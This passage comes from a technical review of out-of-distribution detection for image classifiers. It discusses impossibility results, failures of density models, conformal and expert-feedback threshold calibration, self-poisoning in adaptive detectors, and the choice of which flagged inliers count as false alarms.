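Assuming that the inliers occupy a convex region lets a method safely accept everything between its training examples, but it doesn't rule out a high false positive rate. Suppose 99% of inliers are spread along the edge of a disc and 1% lie inside it. A polygon drawn through the training examples touches the edge only at its corners, so a method that accepts only the polygon flags at least 99% of future inliers, however many examples it has. Requiring the inliers to have a density rules this out, because the edge has zero area and a density can't concentrate inliers there.

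Fang and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for detection to be learnable when there are finitely many possible inlier distributions and the inputs lie in a bounded region. One rule must be nearly optimal both for the inliers and for every outlier distribution that might accompany them. They conclude that detection is learnable when outlier images clearly differ from inliers in both content and style, but that a single algorithm shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar negative results for AUROC. Even the ranking of inputs therefore can't be learned in general, so the obstacle goes beyond the choice of threshold.

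### Why density models do not escape

A density model learns how probable each image is under the training distribution, rather than boundaries between classes, so flagging improbable images seems to be the direct way to find outliers. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this with Glow, an invertible network that computes an exact probability density for every image. They measured the density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a more probable image.

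| Glow trained on | New images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers, SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits, MNIST) |

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a higher density to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. The difference is 1.07 bits per dimension, which over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image amounts to about 3,300 bits, or a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. A detector that flags low densities would therefore flag the photographs before the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model, and with Glow models trained on faces and on ImageNet. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

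They first suspected a term in Glow's formula that measures how much the network stretches the space around an image. This term was higher for the house numbers. But when they trained a version in which the term is the same for all images, the house numbers still had the higher density. They attribute the difference to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

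Even a perfect density model can give outliers higher densities than inliers if the outliers vary less. Suppose the 3,072 values of each inlier are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Apart from a shared constant, the log density under the inlier distribution is minus half the sum of the squared values, which averages −1,536 for inliers and −384 for outliers. The outliers are all near the centre, where the density is highest, but inliers almost never fall there because the region has so little volume.

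The deeper problem is that the density contains only half of the necessary information. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an outlier increases with the ratio

p(x | outlier) / p(x | inlier),

and the density model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the two normal distributions from the worked case above. A model that describes the inliers perfectly has its peak at 0, so its density falls equally on both sides and the detector flags values far from 0 in either direction. The outliers are mainly on the right, which makes the flags on the left nearly all false alarms. At 95% detection, this perfect model flags 67% of inliers, compared with 36% for a detector that simply flags high values.

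Similar conflicts appear in real networks. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis score does, and gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to the inliers grew worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD kept rising. A diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, detected nature photographs reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies even though it had not trained on them.

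Testing whether an image is typical, instead of whether it is probable, fixes some of these cases. In the example with 3,072 values, inliers have a length of about 55 and outliers about 28, so the outliers can be identified by their unusual length. But the test works here because it measures length. Li and colleagues point out that an input with all values equal to zero has a very unusual length but a normal average. Choosing which property to test again requires knowledge of the outliers.

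Zhang and Wischik are more hopeful in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, where they argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled score in its own right, not just a fix for density models. This answers the objection that density is the wrong quantity, but calculating the ratio requires a stand-in for the outlier distribution. A uniform stand-in makes the ratio proportional to the density, so it has the same problems, and a more informative one works well only if it resembles the outliers the detector actually encounters.

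### How far the replies succeed

The impossibility theorems require a method to succeed on every domain in a huge collection, including those with outliers hidden in microscopic gaps between inliers, but real outliers are not chosen by an adversary. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the theorems don't assume. The theorems don't imply a false positive rate for ImageNet, and they are compatible with the large improvements on far-OOD images, so they are not a prediction of high error rates.

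It is a weaker reply to Li and colleagues, whose ImageNet outliers are ordinary photographs. Near-OOD images also lack a clear gap between inliers and outliers, the property that would help most. That is probably one reason the large gains of newer scores on far outliers have hardly carried over to SSB-hard.

Broad pretraining challenges the argument's premise that the network has learned only what separates the inlier classes. A network pretrained on most kinds of object can learn to represent airplanes even if its final task is to label cats and dogs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) supports this indirectly. It reports that training on a single narrow domain, which is common in practice, compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. Its remedy is to also train the network to imitate part of DINOv2's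 features.

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps, and recommend it to anyone who uses a supervised model for detection. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K improve sharply on ImageNet-OOD, with almost no change in classification accuracy. But Li and colleagues caution that ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images, so these networks had already learned about the supposed outliers.

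The reply holds to the extent that pretraining supplies features a narrow classifier lacks. Pretraining seems to supply them for NINCO, where DINOv3-7B avoided most of ResNet-50's misses, but much less so for the closer lookalikes in Fi-ImageNet-1K.

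## The case for controlling the rate through the threshold

Better scores, broader training and cleaner test sets are meant to reduce the overlap between inlier and outlier scores, or to measure it properly, but anyone running a detector today has to work with the overlap that remains. According to the fifth view, false alarm rates are high mainly because the standard measure requires 95% detection. On this view, a user should instead decide how many false alarms are tolerable, set the threshold to match, and accept the resulting detection rate.

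### When outliers are rare

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are outliers. A detector that catches 95% of outliers and has a false alarm rate of 50% raises 950 correct alarms and 499,500 false ones. If its false alarm rate were 5%, it would still raise 49,950 false alarms, or about 53 for every outlier it caught.

For half the alarms to be correct at 95% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be just under 0.1%. If the in-distribution and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal variance, that requires an AUROC of about 99.96%. No near-OOD result on ImageNet comes close, so a user who expects rare outliers can't wait for a better score to solve the problem.

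A team often knows how many false alarms it can check before it knows anything else. If it can check 2,000 alarms per million inputs, the false alarm rate can't exceed about 0.2%, however well the detector works.

### Setting the threshold with inliers alone

Only inliers can cause false alarms, so a user can set the false alarm rate without any outliers. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) run the detector on inliers that the network did not train on. They then use the detector's scores to choose a threshold that flags a small share of these inliers, such as 1%.

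Conformal calibration adds an exact guarantee for a limited number of held-out inliers. The user sets aside n inliers that played no part in training the network or fitting the score, and computes their outlier scores s₁, …, s_n. For a new input x, the detector counts how many of these scores are at least as high as S(x) and computes a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the tolerable false alarm rate. With 999 held-out inliers and α = 5%, it flags x if 49 or fewer of them score as high as x or higher.

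The guarantee is that P(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α for any new inlier x. If x comes from the same source as the held-out inliers, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the top 50. (Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes a false alarm less likely.)

This argument assumes only that the new inlier and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. It assumes nothing about outliers or the shape of the score distribution. Exchangeability fails if the held-out images come from an older camera than the new ones or were used to train the network.

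The number of held-out inliers limits how strict the threshold can be. With n held-out inliers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 inliers. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of inliers the user might have drawn. With 999 inliers and α = 5%, the true rate for one particular set has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a calibrated detector could easily run at 4% or 6%. Vishwakarma and colleagues point to stricter p-values, by Bates and others, whose guarantee holds with high probability for the set actually drawn.

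The guarantee holds even when the score is poor. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) argue this for a detector built on a generative model that converts each image into a vector of noise. If the model is accurate, an inlier's vector should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the detector tests whether it does. An inaccurate model makes inliers look less like pure noise, but calibrating on inliers raises the threshold to compensate. Bomatter and colleagues therefore expect a worse model to miss more outliers but not to raise more false alarms.

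### The detection that remains

Reducing false alarms also makes the detector miss more outliers. In the earlier example of two normal curves one standard deviation apart, the detector catches only 26% of outliers at a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows the detection rate for this detector and two better ones. In all three cases, inlier scores have a mean of 0, and both inlier and outlier scores have a standard deviation of 1.

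| False alarm rate | Outlier mean 1 (AUROC 76%) | Outlier mean 2 (AUROC 92%) | Outlier mean 3.29 (AUROC 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 76% | 98% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 58% |

For the best of these detectors, a strict threshold seems to be a good tradeoff when outliers are rare. Among a million inputs with 1,000 outliers, a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 580 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Raising detection to 95% would catch about 370 more outliers but add almost 49,000 false alarms. No threshold gives a good tradeoff for the weakest detector. It catches about 18 outliers at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 260 at 5%, where it also raises 49,950 false alarms.

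Published results on real images give the share of outliers that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of inliers, which is a 5% false alarm rate. At that threshold, DAVIS on an ImageNet ResNet-50 would catch 77% of the far outliers but only 22% of the SSB-hard test set, which includes some images that are really inliers.

This approach suits robotics because examples of failure are hard to collect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that warn of impending failure in a robot run by a learned controller. One monitor checks for inconsistencies in the robot's behaviour over time, and another uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. The monitors need no examples of failure. A threshold chosen from successful runs alone can limit how many successful runs a monitor interrupts, but it can't guarantee that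 any particular share of failures will be caught.

Calibrating on whole runs also keeps false alarms from piling up over many time steps, as they did in the spacecraft example. The user records the highest score in each of, say, 99 successful runs, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new run exceeds the fifth-highest of these scores. No more than 5% of new successful runs will then set off an alarm, however many steps they contain, as long as conditions stay the same.

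### Limiting missed outliers with expert feedback

A threshold set on inliers doesn't control how many outliers are missed, which some users can't accept. Vishwakarma and colleagues consider misses the more dangerous error, so they fix the missed-outlier rate instead, for example at 5%, and try to minimise how many inliers are sent to experts. They call a missed outlier a false positive, so the "false positive control" in their paper limits the opposite error from the one conformal calibration limits.

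The user has no outliers with which to set the threshold before deployment, so the system starts by flagging every input, and an expert labels each one as an inlier or an outlier. As labelled outliers accumulate, the system raises the threshold and begins to accept inputs with low outlier scores. An expert still checks a random share p of the accepted inputs (20% in the experiments), because the system could not otherwise find the outliers it had accepted.

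If each unflagged input is randomly checked with probability p, each outlier found this way counts 1/p times in the estimate of the missed-outlier rate, to account for the outliers that nobody checked. Suppose 1,000 outliers arrive, the system flags 900 of them, and p is 0.2. Random checks find about 20 of the other 100. Each counts five times, so the estimate is about 100 missed outliers.

To get a rate, the system has to divide this by the total number of outliers, which is unknown. Dividing by the 920 that experts have identified gives 10.9%, slightly above the true 10%. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), a follow-up to the method, divides by the sum of the weights instead. Here that sum is 900 + 5 × 20 = 1,000, which gives the correct rate.

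The estimate could be too low by chance, so the system adds a safety margin. Vishwakarma and colleagues use

ψ = √( (3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] ), with c = 1 − β + β/p².

Here N is the number of outliers observed, β is the share of them found by random checks, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The system picks the highest threshold at which the estimated missed-outlier rate plus ψ is at most 5%. Once N is large enough for the bound to apply, the true rate stays at or below 5% at all later times with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee holds only if inputs arrive independently and the distributions of inliers and outliers don't change.

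With 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.2, the margin ψ falls to 5% only after about 16,600 outliers, and until then the system can't safely accept any inputs. For their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues used a formula of the same form with smaller constants, which they chose by simulating coin tosses. The table shows results on simulated scores: the average number of inputs before the system could accept any, and before its missed-outlier rate came within 2.5 points and 1 point of the 5% limit.

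| Share of outliers | First acceptances | Within 2.5 points of the limit | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 37,534 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 32,473 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 17,312 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 6,500 | 40,240 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives about 354 outliers in every row, so the wait depends on how many outliers have arrived. If only one input in 1,000 is an outlier, experts would have to label about 354,000 inputs before the system accepted its first input. With the wider margin the theorem covers, they would have to label more than 16 million. The method suits a clinic that regularly sees unfamiliar scans much better than a system that rarely receives outliers.

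Even the best threshold leaves experts with many inliers to label. In the simulation, the means of inlier and outlier scores are 2.9 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that misses 5% of outliers flags about 11% of inliers. If outliers are rare, experts would label that 11% and a random fifth of the remaining inputs, or about 29% of all inputs. Fewer random checks would save work but widen the margin, because c contains 1/p². When the means are only one standard deviation apart, limiting misses to 5% sends 74% of inliers to experts, which is the false alarm rate at 95% detection.

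Tests with real images used CIFAR-10 as the inliers and several scores, including KNN. The adaptive threshold kept the missed-outlier rate at or below 5%, whereas a fixed threshold that accepted 95% of inliers far exceeded that limit. Leaving out the margin also led to violations of the limit. These results support the method in practice, though the narrower margin used in the tests has no proof.

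Yamada and colleagues also let the system improve its score. When experts have identified enough new outliers, the system trains a new scoring function to separate all the outliers found so far from the inliers. It adopts the new function only if, at a safe threshold, it accepts clearly more inliers than the old one. Their proof covers a version that estimates misses only from outliers that arrived after this training, since an estimate from the training outliers would be too low. They report that the system accepts more inliers than one with a fixed score at the same limit on misses. Like Outlier Exposure, retraining should help most when future outliers resemble past ones.

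### When inliers or outliers change

Conformal calibration depends on stable inliers, while expert feedback depends on stable outliers. If the inliers change, the feedback method still limits missed outliers, but it may send many more inliers to experts. If the outliers become harder to detect, its estimate of the miss rate will be too low for a while because it still includes earlier, easier outliers.

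Vishwakarma and colleagues tested a change in outliers by switching from digits, house numbers and textures to Tiny ImageNet, scenes and CIFAR-100 after 50,000 inputs. The missed-outlier rate exceeded the limit until the threshold adjusted. Using only the most recent outliers shortened the violation, but the smaller sample permanently widens the margin, so the system flags more inliers than necessary. A more cautious version restarts when it detects a change, and experts must then label every input for a time. Yamada and colleagues likewise claim only that violations are temporary when the outliers change.

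A threshold set on inliers is more vulnerable to changes in the inliers. In the preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, independent researcher Balachandran (2026) tested 96 combinations of network and dataset covering images, text and documents. Detectors calibrated on training inliers for a 10% false alarm rate had an actual rate of 19.4%. When Balachandran calibrated on held-out inliers from the test data instead, the rate was 10.0%.

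The features of new inliers varied more than those of the training inliers, although their averages were about the same. When there are many features, a small increase in variance can greatly raise the false positive rate. Suppose the outlier score is the sum of the squares of 100 independent features, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A threshold of 118.5 flags 10% of inliers. If each variance rises by 6%, the same threshold flags about 20%.

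Shifting the calibration features to match the new averages removed none of the error, as expected if the averages hadn't moved. Rescaling them with the true means and variances of the new inliers removed about 75% of it. When Balachandran estimated those values from the unlabelled inputs, the correction removed only about 38%, probably because some of the inputs were outliers.

Some of the change that Balachandran calls drift may come from fitting. Several of the combinations use the standard CIFAR training and test images, which come from the same collection. A network trained on part of a collection tends to represent those images more tightly than new ones, and Balachandran also rescaled the features using only training inliers. This would break exchangeability even without drift. A user could avoid the error from fitting by keeping some inliers out of training, as conformal calibration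 requires. Correcting for real drift after deployment would require new inliers that someone has checked.

### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Checking inputs by hand takes a lot of work, so some detectors adapt at test time without labels. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a dictionary of features from the most suspect test images. Once the dictionary is full, a new image replaces the least suspect entry only if it is more suspect. An image's outlier score is its similarity to nearby dictionary entries minus its similarity to nearby training inliers. An image therefore scores higher if it resembles earlier suspect images.

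This works well on far outliers. On CIFAR-100, OODD has a far-OOD AUROC of 93.6% and an FPR95 of 24.7%, compared with 82.4% and 53.7% for KNN. On near-OOD, its AUROC is 82.1% and its FPR95 is 57.0%, slightly worse than the maximum logit score's 55.5%. Yang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. However, their AUROCs for older scores match those of OpenOOD v1.5, which treats outliers as the positive class, so these FPR95 figures may be false alarm rates instead.

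A dictionary of suspected outliers can make a detector worse when there are few real outliers to put in it. Balachandran studied OODD-style detectors that add a fixed share of every batch to the dictionary. If a batch contains no outliers, the inputs that look most like outliers are unusual inliers, and the detector stores them as examples of outliers. Similar inliers then get higher outlier scores, which makes them more likely to enter the dictionary too, a process Balachandran calls self-poisoning.

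Let ρ be the share of dictionary entries that are really inliers. In the measurements, the share of new entries that were inliers followed a straight line,

q(ρ) = a + bρ,

with a about 0.05 and b about 0.945. The dictionary's composition stops changing when new entries contain the same share of inliers as old ones, so q(ρ) = ρ. For b below 1, this happens at

ρ = a / (1 − b),

or at 1 if the fraction is larger than that. The rounded values give about 0.91. If existing entries had no influence on new ones, b would be zero and the share would stay at 5%. Feedback thus multiplies a small error rate about 18 times in this model.

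When outliers arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of inputs, inliers came to fill more than 90% of the dictionary. AUROC was 16.3 points lower on average than for the same detector without adaptation, and 11.4 points lower in a repeat with new random seeds. The dictionaries were most contaminated when outliers were rarest, because more batches contained no outliers. With 1% outliers in bursts, adaptation harmed detection in all 96 combinations.

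The collapse was not visible in the false alarm rate. With their thresholds fixed, the poisoned detectors flagged almost nothing, so they raised few false alarms but missed most outliers.

OODD may be more resistant than the detectors in these tests. Balachandran's versions make room by discarding the oldest entries, which can remove real outliers, while OODD keeps the most suspect entries. Yang and colleagues also appear to choose entries only by their similarity to training inliers, in which case existing entries would not affect which images enter. But if the dictionary has more places than there have been outliers so far, something else must fill the rest.

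Balachandran's own remedy, WARDEN, adds an input to its dictionary only if the input is extreme compared with a fixed set of held-out inliers (a p-value below about 0.006 at the tested settings). Because that set is fixed, mistakes can't build on one another, and inliers never made up more than 11.1% of the dictionary in the main tests. But the clean dictionary did not improve detection. WARDEN allots half of its allowed false alarm rate to similarity to the dictionary, and its detection rate was a median of 11 points lower than if the full rate had gone to the ordinary score. A fixed detector with a properly calibrated threshold would have worked better on these features.

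### Recalibrating without labels

Balachandran also proposes CDC, a correction for outdated thresholds that recalibrates on recent unlabelled inputs. Some of these are outliers, so CDC first estimates an upper limit π̂ on their share. It computes a p-value for each recent input against the old training inliers. If nothing had changed and there were no outliers, half of the p-values would be above 0.5. If only 40% are, CDC estimates that 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 20% of the inputs are outliers, then adds an allowance for sampling error.

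It then sets the threshold so that the share of recent inputs above it is

α(1 − π̂) − ε,

where ε is another allowance for sampling error, about two points for 4,000 inputs. With α = 10% and π̂ = 20%, CDC flags about 6% of the recent inputs, and up to 8% of all inputs once sampling error is included. Even if every flagged input were an inlier, the false alarm rate would be at most 8% out of 80%, which is 10%.

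The calculation is safe as long as π̂ is not too low. If inliers have drifted towards higher scores, their p-values fall and π̂ becomes too high, which makes CDC more conservative. π̂ can be too low if the inliers haven't drifted and many outliers have ordinary scores. To guard against this, a user can replace π̂ with a fixed upper limit on the share of outliers. The guarantee then holds as long as the true share doesn't exceed that limit.

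In 1,695 test runs with substantial drift and at most 10% outliers, CDC's false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. In the median run, its detection rate was 67% of that of a detector calibrated on held-out test inliers, and 63% in the repeat with new seeds. Much of this loss occurs because a stricter threshold lowers any detector's detection rate. With the normal curves in the table above, cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 4.2% would preserve 60% of the original detection rate for outliers with mean 1, and 79% for those with mean 2.

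Balachandran proves that any method without labels must lose some detection in the worst case. Suppose a threshold originally flagged 10% of inliers, and now 14.5% of inputs score above it. The inliers may have drifted, with no outliers present. Or the inliers may be unchanged, and 5% of the inputs may be outliers whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the top 10% of inliers. The threshold would then flag all of the outliers and a tenth of the other 95% of inputs, which also makes 14.5%.

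The unlabelled scores are identical in the two cases, so a detector has to use the same threshold for both. To keep false alarms at 10% if the inliers have drifted, it can flag only 10 of the 14.5 percentage points of extra inputs. If those inputs are outliers instead, it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of them. Expert labels for some of the high-scoring inputs would distinguish the two cases, and the detector could then catch all of these outliers without exceeding a 10% false alarm rate.

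## Which flagged inliers count as errors

The usual false alarm rate counts every flagged inlier as a mistake by the detector. Suppose a classifier would label a blurred dog as a cat, but the detector flags the image first. The flag counts as a false alarm because dogs are among the training classes, even though it prevents a wrong prediction, which is what many people use a detector for.

People who explain the high rate differently also disagree about which flags are errors, because the choice affects how good their proposals look. If flagging a misclassified inlier counts as a success, newer scores mostly lose their advantage over softmax. Critics of the benchmarks, who already remove outliers from inlier test sets, would then have more images to relabel. Wider training helps a classifier recognise more unusual images, and a flag on an image it would have recognised is hard to justify.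 Li and colleagues object to scores that confuse ambiguity with novelty, so by their argument a flag on an ambiguous inlier is an error even when it stops a wrong prediction. A user who limits false alarms to 5% has to decide whether the limit covers all inliers or only those the classifier gets right.

### Five rules for inliers

The table below follows the comparison of existing rules in *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, by Reza Averly and Wei-Lun Chao. "Shifted" images are inliers with covariate shift, such as blurred photographs or sketches. Every rule also requires the detector to flag outliers.

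| Rule | Ordinary, classified correctly | Ordinary, misclassified | Shifted, classified correctly | Shifted, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only (the usual rule) | Accept | Accept | Not tested | Not tested |
| Full-spectrum | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Flag every shift | Accept | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Selective classification with outliers | Accept | Flag | Not tested | Not tested |
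| Model-specific | Accept | Flag | Accept | Flag |

Flagging every shifted image could suit an operator who wants to know that a camera has changed, but it also discards correct predictions. Under both the full-spectrum and model-specific rules, a detector should accept a shifted image if the classifier gets it right. The two rules differ only on images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Accepting a blurred dog

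Zhang and colleagues defend the full-spectrum rule, under which a detector trained to recognize dogs as a known class must accept a blurry photo of a dog. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. They also argue that, because systems usually withhold a prediction when the detector flags an image, a detector that flags shifted images keeps the classifier from using whatever ability it has to handle them.

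Their test keeps the outliers of the standard ImageNet benchmarks and adds three kinds of shifted image to the inliers. ImageNet-C has 10,000 images with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 is a later set of photographs collected in much the same way as the original. On ImageNet-1K, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. The table shows three of them. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the network's last layer, and SHE compares an image's features with the average features of its predicted class.

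| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

For softmax, the fall in near-OOD AUROC corresponds to a rise in FPR95 from about 74% to 90%, if inlier and outlier scores are normally distributed with equal variance. MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, had the smallest drop in AUROC, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training with AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC for near outliers to 69.7%, the best result in the comparison, but that still corresponds to an FPR95 of about 82% under the same assumption.

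The same experiment also supports the other side, because the network classified only 54% of the full-spectrum inliers correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones. A detector that followed the full-spectrum rule perfectly would accept all of the full-spectrum inliers, including the 46% that the network misclassified. Zhang and colleagues want classifiers to become robust to such changes, which would remove the conflict, but users have to work with today's classifiers.

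### Whether detectors respond to new classes or new styles

Most outlier datasets differ from ImageNet in both content and style, so a good result on them doesn't show which difference the detector picked up. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built *ImageNet-OOD*, which Li and colleagues later used, to separate the two effects. They took its categories from ImageNet-21K, whose photographs were collected the same way as those in ImageNet-1K, so the classes are new but there is little change in style.

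They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every category broader or narrower than one of them. They also removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday groupings and doesn't, for instance, place cattle under herbivores. They spent 20 hours picking categories that a person can tell apart from the ImageNet classes, and six more on a final check. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 categories, including fried eggs and capacitors.

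This procedure still required a judgement about what counts as a class. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles might equally be described as a classifier of animals and vehicles. A cat would be a new class if the classes are dogs and vehicles, but if they are animals and vehicles, it would be an animal that looks different from the dogs in the training data. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases by working out the most general classes that would still keep the ImageNet labels apart.

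The main experiment divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R into 100 groups each, by the images' distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph. A network trained without labels on a different dataset measured the distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct all detected restyled images of known classes more easily than photographs of new classes at the same distance. This result depends on how that network measures distance, but two further checks don't.

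In one check by Yang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 recognised a photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and the detectors rated the photograph as more ordinary than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still 98% confident. The softmax score still rated the zoomed image as more ordinary than 95% of ImageNet-OOD, but ViM and ReAct rated it as more ordinary than only about 61%.

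The other check used ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so no image should count as more in-distribution than another. The detectors still scored heavily blurred images as outliers and noisy ones as inliers, while performing near chance on ImageNet-OOD. Their scores evidently depend at least partly on image properties that have nothing to do with training.

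Yang and colleagues also tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks under two definitions of success. For new-class detection, every image of a training class is an inlier. For failure detection, the detector should accept only images the classifier labels correctly, so it should flag misclassified inliers as well as outliers. The table shows average AUROCs with ImageNet-OOD as the outliers.

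| Score | ImageNet photographs, new-class | ImageNet photographs, failure | Sketches, new-class | Sketches, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 86.9% | 46.4% | 76.8% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 84.1% | 41.0% | 72.6% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% | 31.8% | 64.7% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 55.0% | 26.3% | 47.2% |

When the inliers are sketches, every score does worse than chance at detecting new classes. The scores usually rate a sketch of a known object as more out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one, and ViM does so more than two-thirds of the time. Much of the problem disappears under the failure definition, which counts flagging a misclassified inlier as correct, because the networks misclassify most sketches.

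On ordinary photographs, which score is better depends on which flagged inliers count as errors. The maximum logit beats softmax by 0.7 points at new-class detection but loses by 2.8 points at failure detection, although both tasks require flagging the same outliers. When Yang and colleagues separated the images by whether the classifier was right, they found that the two scores ranked the outliers almost identically. The 0.7-point gain came from misclassified inliers, which the maximum logit ranked as more typical than softmax did. That is an improvement if the goal is to accept all inliers, but it makes the maximum logit worse at stopping wrong predictions.

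ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so these results may not apply to unfamiliar species, which make up much of the other near-OOD sets.

### Flagging what the classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao propose that the detector should accept an image if the classifier predicts its true class and flag it otherwise, whether the image is an outlier, a sketch or an ordinary photograph. They argue that any rule that ignores the classifier will make mistakes on shifted images. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 36% of ImageNet-R correctly and a CLIP model of similar design classifies 61% correctly, so accepting all these images lets many errors through, while flagging all of them rejects many correct predictions.

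They set the threshold to accept 95% of the inliers the classifier labels correctly, then report a separate rate for each group of images. The softmax score was better than the other four scores at flagging misclassified ImageNet photographs on every network they tried. This is expected, since training pushes the softmax probabilities to reflect which class is correct.

The ImageNet-R results show why it is useful to report acceptance rates separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. With the ResNet-50, softmax accepts 86% of the correctly classified images and 34% of the misclassified ones. Energy accepts 46% of the correctly classified images and 4% of the misclassified ones. The counts below apply these rates to 1,000 ImageNet-R images.

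| | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly, but flagged | 51 | 194 |
| Misclassified and flagged | 420 | 611 |
| Misclassified, but accepted | 218 | 27 |
| False alarm rate over all 1,000 | 47% | 81% |
| False alarm rate over the 362 classified correctly | 14% | 54% |

Most of the softmax detector's false alarms are useful warnings that the classifier is wrong. The energy detector rejects nearly every wrong prediction, but it also rejects more than half of the correct ones, and those rejections count as errors under both the full-spectrum and the model-specific rule. The high false positive rate on shifted images is therefore only partly due to how errors are defined.

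The model-specific rule has its own drawbacks. Retraining the classifier can turn an image that the detector should flag into one that it should accept. Under the rule, the detector should also accept an unrecognisable image if the classifier happens to guess its label correctly. The rule ignores why the classifier failed, which matters to people who use detectors to collect examples of new categories. A flag on a badly lit photo of a known category, such as a dog, doesn't help them.

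### One threshold, two false alarm rates

The choice of rule changes the false alarm rate at 95% detection even without any shifted images. The ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When the softmax score's threshold is set to accept 95% of the correctly classified photographs, it also accepts 61.7% of the misclassified ones, 29.6% of the iNaturalist outliers and 65.2% of SSB-hard.

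Suppose the scores of each group follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, and the correctly classified inliers have mean 0. The threshold is then 1.645, and a group with mean m has a share Φ(1.645 − m) below it. Solving for m gives means of 1.35 for misclassified inliers, 2.18 for iNaturalist and 1.25 for SSB-hard. Misclassified inliers therefore have slightly higher outlier scores, on average, than the near outliers in SSB-hard.

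The threshold has to drop to 2.18 − 1.645, or about 0.54, to catch 95% of iNaturalist, and to −0.39 to catch 95% of SSB-hard. The table shows the share of each group of inliers that the detector flags at each threshold.

| Outliers to catch | Inliers classified correctly | Misclassified inliers | All inliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30% | 79% | 41% |
| SSB-hard | 65% | 96% | 73% |

With iNaturalist as the outliers, which are easier to detect, the detector flags 414 of every 1,000 inliers, and the classifier gets 189 of those 414 wrong. Counting only the inliers that the classifier gets right lowers the false alarm rate from 41% to 30%, or by about a quarter. The rate falls less for near outliers, where it is highest. With SSB-hard, it falls from 73% to 65%.

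The normal curves are an assumption, but they fit well here. They predict that a threshold accepting 95% of all inliers would miss 54% of iNaturalist and 85% of SSB-hard, close to the measured rates of 52.8% and 84.5%.

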